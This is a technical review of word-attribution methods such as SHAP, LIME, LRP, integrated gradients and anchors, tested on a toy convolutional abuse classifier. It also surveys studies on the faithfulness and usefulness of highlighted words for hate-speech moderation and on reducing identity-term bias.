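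In "you idiot", filter A receives a relevance of 4 and filter B receives 2. Dividing A's 4 points between the words requires a decision about how to treat the bias, which the network's calculations don't determine. Splitting the bias equally between the words, as in the FIND experiments, gives "you" a score of 2 × (2 − 1.5) = 1 and "idiot" a score of 2 × (3 − 1.5) + 2 = 5. Leaving the bias out of the proportions gives 1.6 and 4.4, the same scores as integrated gradients.

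Gholizadeh and Zhou note that LRP cannot separate a word's own effect from its joint effect with its neighbours. The score of 5 for "idiot", for example, combines 2 points that the word adds by itself with 3 that depend on "you".

In "you idiot, you fool", the two n-grams tie, and the software picks one. If it picks "you idiot", both LRP and the gradient methods give "fool" no credit. The comment's writer might conclude that only "idiot" was a problem, delete it, and find the comment still flagged.

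### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the output when only the words in S are present, and let n be the number of words in the set N. The Shapley value of word i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

A word's Shapley value is the average amount the word adds when the words are inserted in a random order. "You" adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 2. "Idiot" adds 2 or 6, an average of 4. Shapley values therefore divide the interaction equally between the two words. SHAP, the most widely used version, usually replaces missing inputs with values from other data, instead of blanks, and averages the results.

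These are the scores for "you idiot":

| Method | "you" | "idiot" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.6 | 4.4 | 6 |
| LRP, bias shared equally | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 4 | 6 |

"You rock" and "they rock" both have a logit of −2.5, so "you" is not a mildly abusive word worth 2 points wherever it appears, though a reader could easily conclude that from the last row.

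In "you idiot, you fool", with both "you"s kept, each insult gets a Shapley value of 3. This is better than occlusion's zeros, since the insults account for the 6 points. But it suggests that deleting one insult would remove half the evidence, when it would remove none. A network that added 6 points only if both insults were present would also give them 3 each, although deleting either would remove all 6 points. In their comparison of methods, Gholizadeh and Zhou credit SHAP with distinguishing joint effects. One Shapley value per word cannot do this, because the values are the same whether the network needs both insults or only one.

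The values also depend on whether the method removes repeated words separately or together. If it removes all four words separately, each "you" gets 1 and each insult gets 2. If it removes both "you"s together, as one vocabulary item, "you" gets 2.67 and each insult gets 1.67. "You" then looks like the most abusive word in the comment, even though the text and the network are the same.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the words, about a million runs for 20 words. Kernel SHAP approximates the values from a sample of subsets. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a weighted sum of ten inputs and found average errors of 0.04 to 0.07 with 100 of the 1,024 subsets. Inputs don't interact in a weighted sum, so the test provides little evidence of Kernel SHAP's accuracy when they do.

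### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes thousands of copies of a text with different words removed, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from the words that remain. Each word's score is its coefficient in that sum. If LIME fitted the four versions of "you idiot" with equal weight, it would give "you" a score of 2 and "idiot" a score of 4, the same as their Shapley values. Its prediction would be off by one point on every version, because a weighted sum of the individual words can't reproduce the interaction between them.

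Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what the standard software does. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a random number s from 1 to d and deletes s words, including all their repetitions. By default it makes 5,000 copies. Each copy gets the weight

exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. A copy that has lost half its words gets a weight of about 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets about 0.02.

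They proved several reassuring results for models whose only input is which words occur and how often. The scores approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. When a rule requires several words to be present, those words get clearly positive scores and the others get scores near zero. For long texts and a large bandwidth, their approximations imply that each of p required words gets about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), which is 0.5 for two words and 0.3 for three.

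The same formulas also give two words 0.5 each when either one is enough on its own, so LIME's scores don't distinguish "and" from "or" in this case either.

The guarantee is limited because the number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of d, but Mardaoui and Garreau found that scores from 5,000 copies matched the predicted scores well in their experiments. They consider the default bandwidth hard to justify because changing the bandwidth, ν, can change a score's sign. In one review, "came" counted against the prediction when ν was about 0.1 and in favour of it when ν was above 0.2.

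Deleting words causes another problem in a convolutional network, where order matters. The toy network gives "You are an idiot" a logit of −0.5. If the software deletes "are" and "an" and closes the gap, the text becomes "you idiot" and the logit rises to 3.5. LIME could then give "are" and "an" negative scores, as if they were signs of politeness. Replacing the words with blanks avoids this because the other words stay in place.

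### Scores for pairs of words

The simplest repair is to report interactions alongside the scores for single words. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between two words over the possible sets of other words present:

I_ij = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i,j}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

When only two words can be removed, there is nothing to average, so the index is +4 for "you idiot" and −6 for the two insults with both "you"s kept. A positive value means that the words reinforce each other, and a negative value means that each can partly substitute for the other. If all four words of "you idiot, you fool" can be removed, the index is +2.67 for each "you" and its insult, and −3.33 for the two insults. These values reflect the structure of the comment much better than the single-word values of 1 and 2.

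A 20-word comment has 190 pairs of words, and some effects involve three or more words. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for computing interaction scores becomes impractical at about 20 inputs, while SPEX, the predecessor of ProxySPEX, can handle about 1,000. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few combinations of words matter and looks for them with a sparse Fourier transform. The transform rewrites the model's output as a weighted sum of patterns that equal 1 or −1 depending on which words are present.

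The formulas for the toy network used products such as yi, which are 1 only when all the words in them are present. *SPEX* avoids products because they can amplify small irregularities in the outputs. Max-pooling is another reason to avoid them. If any one of ten insults produces the full effect, the formula needs 1,023 products, each with a coefficient as large as that effect. In the Fourier version, every coefficient except the constant is about a thousandth of that size, so leaving most of them out does little harm. The method is still partly empirical, since *SPEX* leaves the theoretical analysis to later work.

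### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition scores any chosen set of words or characters directly. It splits every value inside the network into a part β that comes from the chosen set and a part γ that comes from everything else. *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (Godin, Demuynck and colleagues, 2018) extended the method from recurrent networks to convolutional ones. The networks in that paper took the characters of a single word as input and predicted grammatical properties such as gender and number.

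The split is exact in the filters, where β is the sum of the slot scores from the chosen set and γ is the sum of the others. At a ReLU, the method averages over all orders in which β, γ and the bias could be added, much as Shapley values do. For max-pooling, it takes β and γ from the position with the highest total. Multiplying β by the output weights gives the score of the set.

To check the method, Godin and colleagues added an artificial character to singular Spanish words with probability p and to plural ones with probability 1 − p, then trained a network to classify words as singular or plural. At p = 1, the character appeared in every singular word and no plural ones, and the method always gave it the highest score. As p fell towards 0.5, where the character carries no information about the class, the highest score shifted to the real singular endings. The method can evidently find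 a single character that decides an output, but the test does not show whether it measures interactions correctly.

In the toy network, the method gives "you" about 3.3, "idiot" about 6.3 and the pair "you idiot" 9. The pair scores less than the sum of the two words' scores, which suggests that the words overlap, when they actually reinforce each other. This happens because the method always counts the bias as coming from outside the chosen set, and the negative bias makes filter A require both words.

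The method did well at finding meaningful groups of characters. Linguists had marked which characters express each grammatical property, and in 76% to 93% of cases, one of the two highest-scoring runs of neighbouring characters matched their marking. Godin and colleagues also examined Spanish words that end in "a", as feminine words often do, but are not feminine. The network wrongly classified 44 of them as feminine and got 199 right. The strongest evidence for "feminine" was similar in both groups, but the evidence against it seemed stronger in the words the network got right. In "gusta" ("likes"), for example, the stem "gust" outweighed the final "a". Stronger evidence against "feminine" is a plausible explanation for the correct classifications, but the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.070, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

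### Anchors

Anchors looks for the smallest set of words that is enough to keep the label the same, instead of dividing credit among words. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) describes how the default software tests a candidate set. It keeps the words in the set and replaces each of the others with probability one half, using an unknown-word marker. The share of these altered texts that keep the original label is the set's precision, which must be at least 0.95.

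For "you idiot", the method returns both words, because keeping just one gives a precision of 0.5. For "you idiot, you fool", keeping either "you idiot" or "you fool" gives a precision of 1, and the method returns one of the two. The returned words are enough for a flag, but a reader could easily assume that the comment would pass without them.

Lopardo and colleagues analysed a version of Anchors that checks every possible set of words, for models that ignore word order. This version never includes a word that the model ignores, although the default software sometimes does. They also found that repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. This is below the 0.95 threshold, so the anchor has to include "very".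 A fifth "very" raises the chance to about 0.97, so "good" alone passes the threshold and "very" disappears from the explanation, although the model still requires it.

For linear classifiers, Anchors tends to pick the words with the largest positive weights, adjusted for how rare each word is. In neural networks, gradients adjusted in the same way predicted the anchors fairly well. The average overlap between the predicted and actual sets, measured as shared words divided by all words in either set, was 0.45 to 0.76. Overlap was usually higher for texts the network classified with low confidence. When confidence was very high, many different anchors were good enough, and the software chose among them almost at random.

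### Scoring features and tracing them back to n-grams

Another approach assigns credit only to the pooled features, whose contributions to the logit are additive, and reports the n-gram that produced each feature. In "you idiot", the 4 points from feature A go to the whole phrase, so the method doesn't have to divide them between the two words.

Zhao and colleagues applied SHAP to the features of a network trained on Amazon electronics reviews. Because the network's output layer is linear, each feature's SHAP value for the logit is its contribution minus its average contribution, if missing features take their average values. These values can therefore be calculated without sampling subsets of features.

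Zhao and colleagues merged identical or overlapping n-grams picked by different filters and added their scores. In one review, this gave "am extremely pleased with" a score of 3.749, although no single filter contributed more than 0.666 to that score. The merged score is a better guide to the phrase's importance. But merging can join separate points, as in "beautiful colors easy set up". The lists of top positive n-grams also include "rca" and "i have had", which don't describe quality.

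The approach also ignores n-grams that max-pooling discards. In "you idiot, you fool", "you idiot" might get all 6 points and "you fool" none. Recording each filter's second-best n-gram too would help, since that determines how far the feature falls if the best one is removed. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) sorts n-grams into those sufficient for the decision and those necessary for it. Here each insult phrase is sufficient and neither is necessary, which describes the situation better than any score. But the method considers only n-grams that max-pooling selected, so it could miss "you fool".

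In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2021), Zhao, Singh and colleagues explain networks with more layers after the pooling by using the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of its input space. Their network for Yelp reviews had 621 regions. A penalty on the weights reduced this to six and left accuracy at about 90.7%. Three of the six regions contained only one test review each, so three sets of weights covered almost all the test reviews. Zhao and colleagues rank n-grams by these weights alone, which ignores how strongly each n-gram matched its filter. Deleting an important phrase may also move a review into another region, where the weights are different.

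Researchers now apply SHAP to the features of sparse autoencoders in a similar way. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores computed for each of 100 sentences with scores averaged over many sentences, and checked both by switching features off. The sentence-level scores were better at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also seemed better at predicting which features mattered most, but much of this advantage came from separating active features from inactive ones, and it disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence.

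### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether users can infer from attributions how a model would respond to a change in one input. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

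The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can take many values near its current one, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour the user wants to test for within that range with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, outside it.

ReLU networks of moderate size can meet the second assumption. Under these conditions, every possible score is compatible with every possible behaviour near the input. A test that uses only the score must therefore satisfy

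specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

in the worst case. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Random guessing does equally well.

Suppose a model has one input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and its output rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line as the input goes from 0 to 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be 1. Suppose instead that the output rises to 1.2 when the input reaches 0.8, then falls to 1 when the input reaches 1. The score must still be 1, but increasing the input slightly now lowers the output.

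The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not imply that every SHAP score is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could predict if increasing or decreasing an input would raise the output, and whether it could detect inputs that barely mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at both tasks on almost all the datasets. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

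They did not test text, and a word has only two values, present or blank, which is too few for the theorem's first assumption. But the two insults show the same kind of failure. Each could score 3 in a network where deleting one insult changes nothing, and also in a network where deleting one removes the whole effect. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also finds that single-input scores can fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It recommends scoring groups instead, which would give "you idiot" a single score of 6.

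*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one training run produces a network that relies more on "idiot" and another produces an equally good one that relies more on "fool". A faithful ranking has to put a different word first for each network, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete. Averaging the scores over many networks makes them more stable, but a user who wants to know why one particular network flagged a comment needs that network's scores.

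### Narrower questions that attributions can answer

One reply to these results is that attributions still work under stricter conditions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. SHAP and Anchors are not informative about decision trees in general, but become informative if the trees are known to be shallow. Gradients become informative if the model's output is known to change slowly and smoothly. A developer could therefore make an explanation more useful by disclosing such facts about the model.

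Another reply is to redefine the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that Shapley values can rank inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a new definition that avoids all known cases of this kind. This is useful, but it does not rule out new cases.

The most practical approach is to decide what question the explanation should answer before choosing a method. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that attribution methods are all said to measure importance but give such different results that they cannot be measuring the same thing. They contrast these methods with Anchors and with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would lead to a different prediction. *On the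 Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that SHAP divides up the model's output, while a counterfactual concerns only the decision. For "you idiot, you fool", a counterfactual would be that the comment would pass if both insults were removed, which is more useful to the person who wrote it than a score of 3 for each insult.

SHAP can also serve the more limited purpose of choosing which inputs to discard. A common practice is to drop those whose average absolute SHAP score is small, and *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) defines precisely what it would mean for this to be safe.

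For questions about specific changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. Continuous inputs can require a lot of runs. In one of their examples, detecting whether any of ten inputs matters takes about 20,000. Words often require far fewer. Replacing every word and every pair of words in a 20-word comment takes 210 runs, which would be enough to find both the reinforcement in "you idiot" and the redundancy in "you idiot, you fool". If a comment contained three interchangeable insults, they would seem to have no effect in any of those runs, and checking all groups of three would take another 1,140.

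## Are highlighted words faithful and useful explanations of abuse decisions?

Highlighting is faithful if it marks the words the classifier relied on, and useful if it helps someone judge or correct the decision. An explanation can be one without the other. Most tests of highlighting in abuse detection used recurrent networks or transformers, so their results may not hold for a one-layer convolutional network.

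### Deleting the highlighted words

If a classifier relied on a word, deleting the word should change its output. *Explaining Offensive Language Detection* (Risch, Ruff and Krestel, 2020) uses this idea to compare explanations on about 220,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them toxic. It tests four classifiers, none of them convolutional. Naive Bayes combines the probabilities of single words, and the support vector machine (SVM) computes a weighted sum of word frequencies. The other two are LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and one of them has an attention mechanism, which gives each position in the text a weight.

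Naive Bayes and the attention mechanism provide their own word scores. For the SVM and the plain LSTM, Risch and colleagues computed scores with LRP and LIME. They took the comments that each classifier had correctly flagged as toxic, deleted the highest-scoring word, ran the classifier again, and repeated this with the next word. After four deletions, every classifier classified more than 80% of these comments as harmless. The scores evidently identify words that affect the classification, mostly swear words. But the comparison does not include deleting four random words, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the ranking.

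The SVM's accuracy fell fastest, but Risch and colleagues warn against concluding that it had the best explanations, because each classifier started with a different set of comments. The LSTM had caught comments that are toxic only in context, which are harder to make harmless by deleting a few words. Using only comments that all the classifiers had caught would leave a small, easy set. LIME also has an unfair advantage in this test because it computes its scores by deleting words. It took up to 40 times as long as LRP.

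Their other measure, the explanatory power index (EPI), involves no deletion. It multiplies each word's vector by the word's score and adds up the results, so that each comment becomes one summary vector. A simple program then labels each comment by a vote among the k comments with the most similar summaries. The EPI is the percentage of these labels that match the original classifier's, for the best value of k. The table also gives each classifier's F-score for toxic comments:

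| Classifier | F-score | EPI without word scores | EPI, LRP | EPI, LIME | EPI, own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 66.8 | | | | 82.3 |
| SVM | 73.6 | 87.6 | 93.4 | 93.1 | |
| LSTM | 74.4 | 84.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 | |
| LSTM with attention | 76.4 | | | | 92.0 |

A high EPI shows that the scores contain information about the label, but they may not identify the right words. Suppose an explanation gave every word +1 in flagged comments and −1 in all others. Comments share so many common words that their average vectors point in similar directions, so these scores would make the two groups' vectors point in opposite directions. The EPI would probably be close to 100, even though the scores would not show which words mattered. LRP may benefit from a milder version of this effect, because its scores add up to roughly the classifier's output and are much smaller in harmless comments.

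Faithful scores can also look wrong. *Offensive Language Detection Explained*, a short version of the study by Risch, Ruff and Krestel, gives the example "Nobody got killed. Please tell me why you are an ignorant fool?" The SVM's explanation highlights "killed" as well as "fool", because the software shortens "killed" to "kill" before classifying the text. A moderator might dismiss the explanation as bad, but it correctly reveals a flaw in the classifier.

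Another example, "she looks like a horse", contains no word that is offensive by itself. Only the plain LSTM classified it correctly, and Risch and colleagues conclude that word scores fail for such implicit abuse. An explanation of a convolutional network with filters of width 4 could at least highlight "looks like a horse" as a unit, if the network had learned to detect the phrase.

### Why the order of deletion misleads

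The toy network needs both words of "you idiot", so an explanation that attributes the decision entirely to "you" does as well in a deletion test as one that attributes it entirely to "idiot".

Redundant words cause a different error. These are the logits for "you idiot, you fool" as blanks replace its words in three different orders:

| Order of deletion | After one word | After two | After three |
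|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot", "fool" | 3.5 | −2.5 | |
| first "you", second "you" | 3.5 | −0.5 | |
| first "you", "idiot", "fool" | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |

The last order begins with "you idiot", which is enough to trigger the flag and explains well why the network flagged the comment. Yet this order does worst in the test, because "you fool" keeps the logit high until the third deletion. Ranking the two "you"s first does as well as ranking the two insults first.

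Measuring both comprehensiveness and sufficiency is a partial remedy. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing all the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near or below zero. If we highlight "you idiot" in the longer comment, both measures are 0, correctly indicating that the phrase is enough for the flag but not necessary.

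*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for a CNN-GRU classifier, the partly convolutional design that Wang examined. The classifier was tested on posts from HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts in which people marked the words behind their labels. Removing the words that LIME highlighted lowered the classifier's probability by 0.316 on average, while keeping only those words raised it by 0.082. So the highlighted words were usually enough for the decision, but much of the evidence remained after they were removed. This could reflect redundancy, but LIME may also have missed important words.

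### Matching the words that people mark

HateXplain also lets researchers measure plausibility, or how closely highlights match the words that people marked. For the CNN-GRU classifier, the F-score for individual words was only 0.385. The score could be low because LIME described the classifier badly, or because the classifier relied on different words than people did.

The newer work on plausibility uses transformers. Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT with an extra penalty for differences between its attention weights and the human marks. In the table, overlap is an F-score that counts a match only if the highlighted and marked words overlap by more than half:

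| BERT, explained by attention | Overlap | F-score for words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Trained on human marks | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The highlights became much more similar to human highlights. The paper also calls them more faithful, but the evidence is mixed because sufficiency improved while comprehensiveness got slightly worse. The penalty applied to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the parts that compute attention weights. A network could learn to reproduce human highlights in that head while its classification depends on other parts of the model.

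These measures also depend on how many words a method highlights. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) finds that a RoBERTa model trained for fairness matches human marks better than ordinary RoBERTa or BERT. The paper highlights every word that scores above the median for its post, which is about half of the post even when only a few words matter. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered confidence by more than 0.7 on HateXplain, the largest drop of any method it tested. The selections ranged from 3 to 25 words, and removing 25 words would delete most of a short post.

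### Necessary words and sufficient words

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives each word two scores. A word's necessity is the probability that changing it reverses the classifier's decision. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it to a similar, unflagged text that lacks it makes the classifier flag that text.

In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity for a hate-speech classifier, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because most sentences that mention women are harmless.

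Necessity and sufficiency scores can separate cases that Shapley values do not distinguish. If a network needs both of two words, each word has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, and if either word is enough, these values are reversed.

To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues make about 100 altered texts per word:

1. They mask a random set of words. The set includes the word in question when they estimate necessity, and leaves it out when they estimate sufficiency.
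2. A language model based on GPT-2 fills each gap with one to seven words.
3. The classifier labels the new texts. Necessity is a weighted average of how often the decision changes, and sufficiency is a weighted average of how often it stays the same, minus a baseline rate.

For necessity, a text with k masked words gets a weight proportional to 1/k, so that the masked words share the credit for a change. For sufficiency, the remaining words share the credit, so the weight is 1/(n − k), where n is the number of words in the original text. Masking several words at once saves time but makes the scores less clear-cut than in the two-word example.

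They trained the language model only on harmless comments. Otherwise it might complete a sentence about women with an insult, and the explanation would attribute the flag to "women" instead of the insult. Natural replacements also avoid the odd texts that deletion produces. The results were still uneven, and the quality tended to fall as the number of gaps rose.

All six classifiers they tested were BERT models. They trained two on each of three datasets, one to detect hate speech and one to detect abuse in general. They computed the scores for "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, then counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups. In these three cases, the SHAP scores are almost equal:

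| Classifier | Word | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta tweets, abuse | Muslims | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson tweets, abuse | Muslims | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Founta tweets, hate | women | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |

SHAP did not show that the first classifier flagged most harmless sentences about Muslims and the third flagged hardly any about women, whereas sufficiency ranked the three classifiers correctly. LIME did worse than SHAP, giving "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in a classifier that flagged 78% of the harmless mentions.

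Low necessity should indicate the opposite fault, reacting to hostile language whatever its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups and flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". But the results, from six classifiers and two groups, support necessity less well than sufficiency as a warning sign. For example, the Davidson hate-speech classifier had a necessity of only 0.58 for "women" but flagged just 2% of the complaints about objects.

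The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it would also work on a convolutional network. Researchers could then check the method's scores against the network's slot scores and output weights.

### Testing a concept instead of a word

Word scores explain one text at a time. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) examined whether classifiers treat the presence of an idea as enough to label a text abusive. Its main example was describing a protected group with negative emotion words. "[Group] are disgusting" is hateful, but "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" is not.

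They used a method called TCAV on three RoBERTa classifiers. It takes the internal vectors for sentences that express the concept and for random tweets, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction v that points towards the concept then serves as a measuring stick. For a text with internal vector z, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(z) · v

where h is the logit for abuse and ∇h is its gradient. S is positive if moving the text slightly towards the concept makes it look more abusive. One score, the direction score, is the share of 2,000 tweets with a positive S. Nejadgholi and colleagues added a magnitude score, which sums the positive values and divides by the number of tweets.

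For comparison, they measured how well each classifier separated 140 hateful sentences from 140 harmless ones that contained the same concept. They averaged accuracy over all decision thresholds and subtracted it from 1, so a classifier that could not tell the two kinds apart would score 0.50. The classifier trained on TweetEval scored 0.50, the one trained on Civil Comments 0.41, and the one trained on Jigsaw 0.40. The TweetEval classifier also had the highest magnitude score, 0.15, compared with 0.05 for Civil Comments and 0.04 for Jigsaw.

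The two measures agreed less well when the researchers tested single emotions and unprotected groups. For anger, Civil Comments did almost as badly on the test sentences as TweetEval (0.35 and 0.36), but its magnitude score was only 0.02, compared with 0.17 for TweetEval. A developer who had only the magnitude scores would have thought Civil Comments was safe. Nejadgholi and colleagues caution that the scores are meant for comparing classifiers and that a low score does not prove that a classifier is sound.

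TCAV would be simpler for a one-layer convolutional network if v were a direction in the space of pooled features. The gradient of the logit would then be the output weights, which are the same for every text. The direction score could therefore only be 0 or 1, and the dot product of the output weights and v would contain all the information.

### Do highlights help people catch mistakes?

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested highlights on people recruited online. First, 108 people rated 96 Wikipedia comments, with 54 ratings for each comment. Then another 480 people each saw 48 of the comments and chose from four ranges to guess what share of the raters had called each one toxic. Correct guesses earned a bonus.

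The experiment had a 2×2 design that varied whether participants saw a recurrent network's prediction and whether they saw the words it highlighted. Carton and colleagues chose many comments that the network got wrong, so that good explanations could expose its mistakes. The network chose the right range for only 37.5% of the comments.

| Shown with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with network | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
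|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Neither kind of help significantly changed people's accuracy. Seeing the prediction made people agree with the network more, whether it was right or wrong, and adding highlights did not make them more selective about when to agree. The highlights did save the extra time people otherwise spent considering the prediction.

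Highlights alone led people to mistake fewer harmless comments for toxic ones but to miss more toxic comments. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked the rest. The network also tended to highlight nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and participants questioned the lack of highlights less than they questioned highlighted words.

Another group of 80 participants saw highlights from a simple list of toxic keywords, which did not always match the network's reasons. Their accuracy was 51.8%, not significantly different from the 52.4% with the network's highlights. Making highlights more faithful may therefore do little to help people who use them this way. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The network was also unusually unreliable on these comments,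 and the participants were not trained moderators.

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, studied 25 professional Snapchat moderators. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged passages. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

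The policy rule had no measurable effect on speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, without a significant change in accuracy, and 84% of the moderators said they preferred them. But the study did not include plain highlights, so it cannot show whether the labels or the marking of passages saved the time. The researchers also took the tags from human annotations and deliberately made 20% of them wrong. The best available model for producing such tags had an F-score of only about 53%.

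Highlighting swear words may add little for moderators, who tend to notice them anyway. *HateBuffer* (2025) studied software that softens offensive text to protect moderators, and found that participants who could see the original wording often relied on explicit expressions to decide. Moderators would need more help with abuse that looks harmless, but word scores do worst on this kind of abuse.

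### Training a convolutional network to ignore identity terms

Developers can also use attributions to change a classifier. Liu and Avci (2019) did this in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, using a network of Kim's design trained on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. The unmodified network gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" a score of 0.085, and integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to "gay".

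They added a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ_i a_i²

The sum covers the identity terms in a comment, a_i is the integrated-gradients score of term i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then has to find other evidence of toxicity. Afterwards, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144. The table shows averages over five training runs, with fairness measured on templates like those of Dixon and colleagues:

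| Training | F-score, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Same marker for all identity terms | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on attributions | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty removed nearly all the measured bias without making the classifier worse on ordinary comments. This is a much larger improvement than Dixon and colleagues got by adding harmless texts, though the two studies did not necessarily use the same identity terms. Replacing every identity term with one marker made the groups equal by design but discarded useful information. The penalty's main practical drawback was that training took 30 minutes instead of one.

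The template results matter because they show that the predictions themselves became nearly equal across groups. Low attributions alone would prove little, because training aimed for them. But the templates are artificial, and someone has to list the identity terms in advance. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that the network learns to ignore an identity term even when a writer uses it as an insult.

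They also tried the reverse, rewarding high attributions to a list of toxic words. This helped a lot when the network had only 1% or 5% of the training data. But with so little data, flagging every comment that contained a listed word worked better than either network.

### Finding and reducing bias in transformers

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of attribution methods on BERT, RoBERTa and three larger language models. In each comment that mentioned a group, they replaced the group term with another, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether the attribution for the original term predicted this change.

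The best methods identified fairly well which predictions depended on the group mentioned. One test ranked the language model Qwen3-4B's predictions on 4,000 comments about race by the size of the gradient at the group term. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half of the ranking and 0.09 in the bottom half. Using a much larger language model to label each prediction as biased or not worked less well, with average changes of 4.42 points for the predictions labeled biased and 2.35 for the others.

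Occlusion was among the best methods for BERT, which is unsurprising because the bias measure also works by replacing the group term. Developers who can swap the terms can measure this bias directly. Direct measurement also worked better than attributions for choosing the fairest of several models, and Wang and colleagues advise against using attributions for that task.

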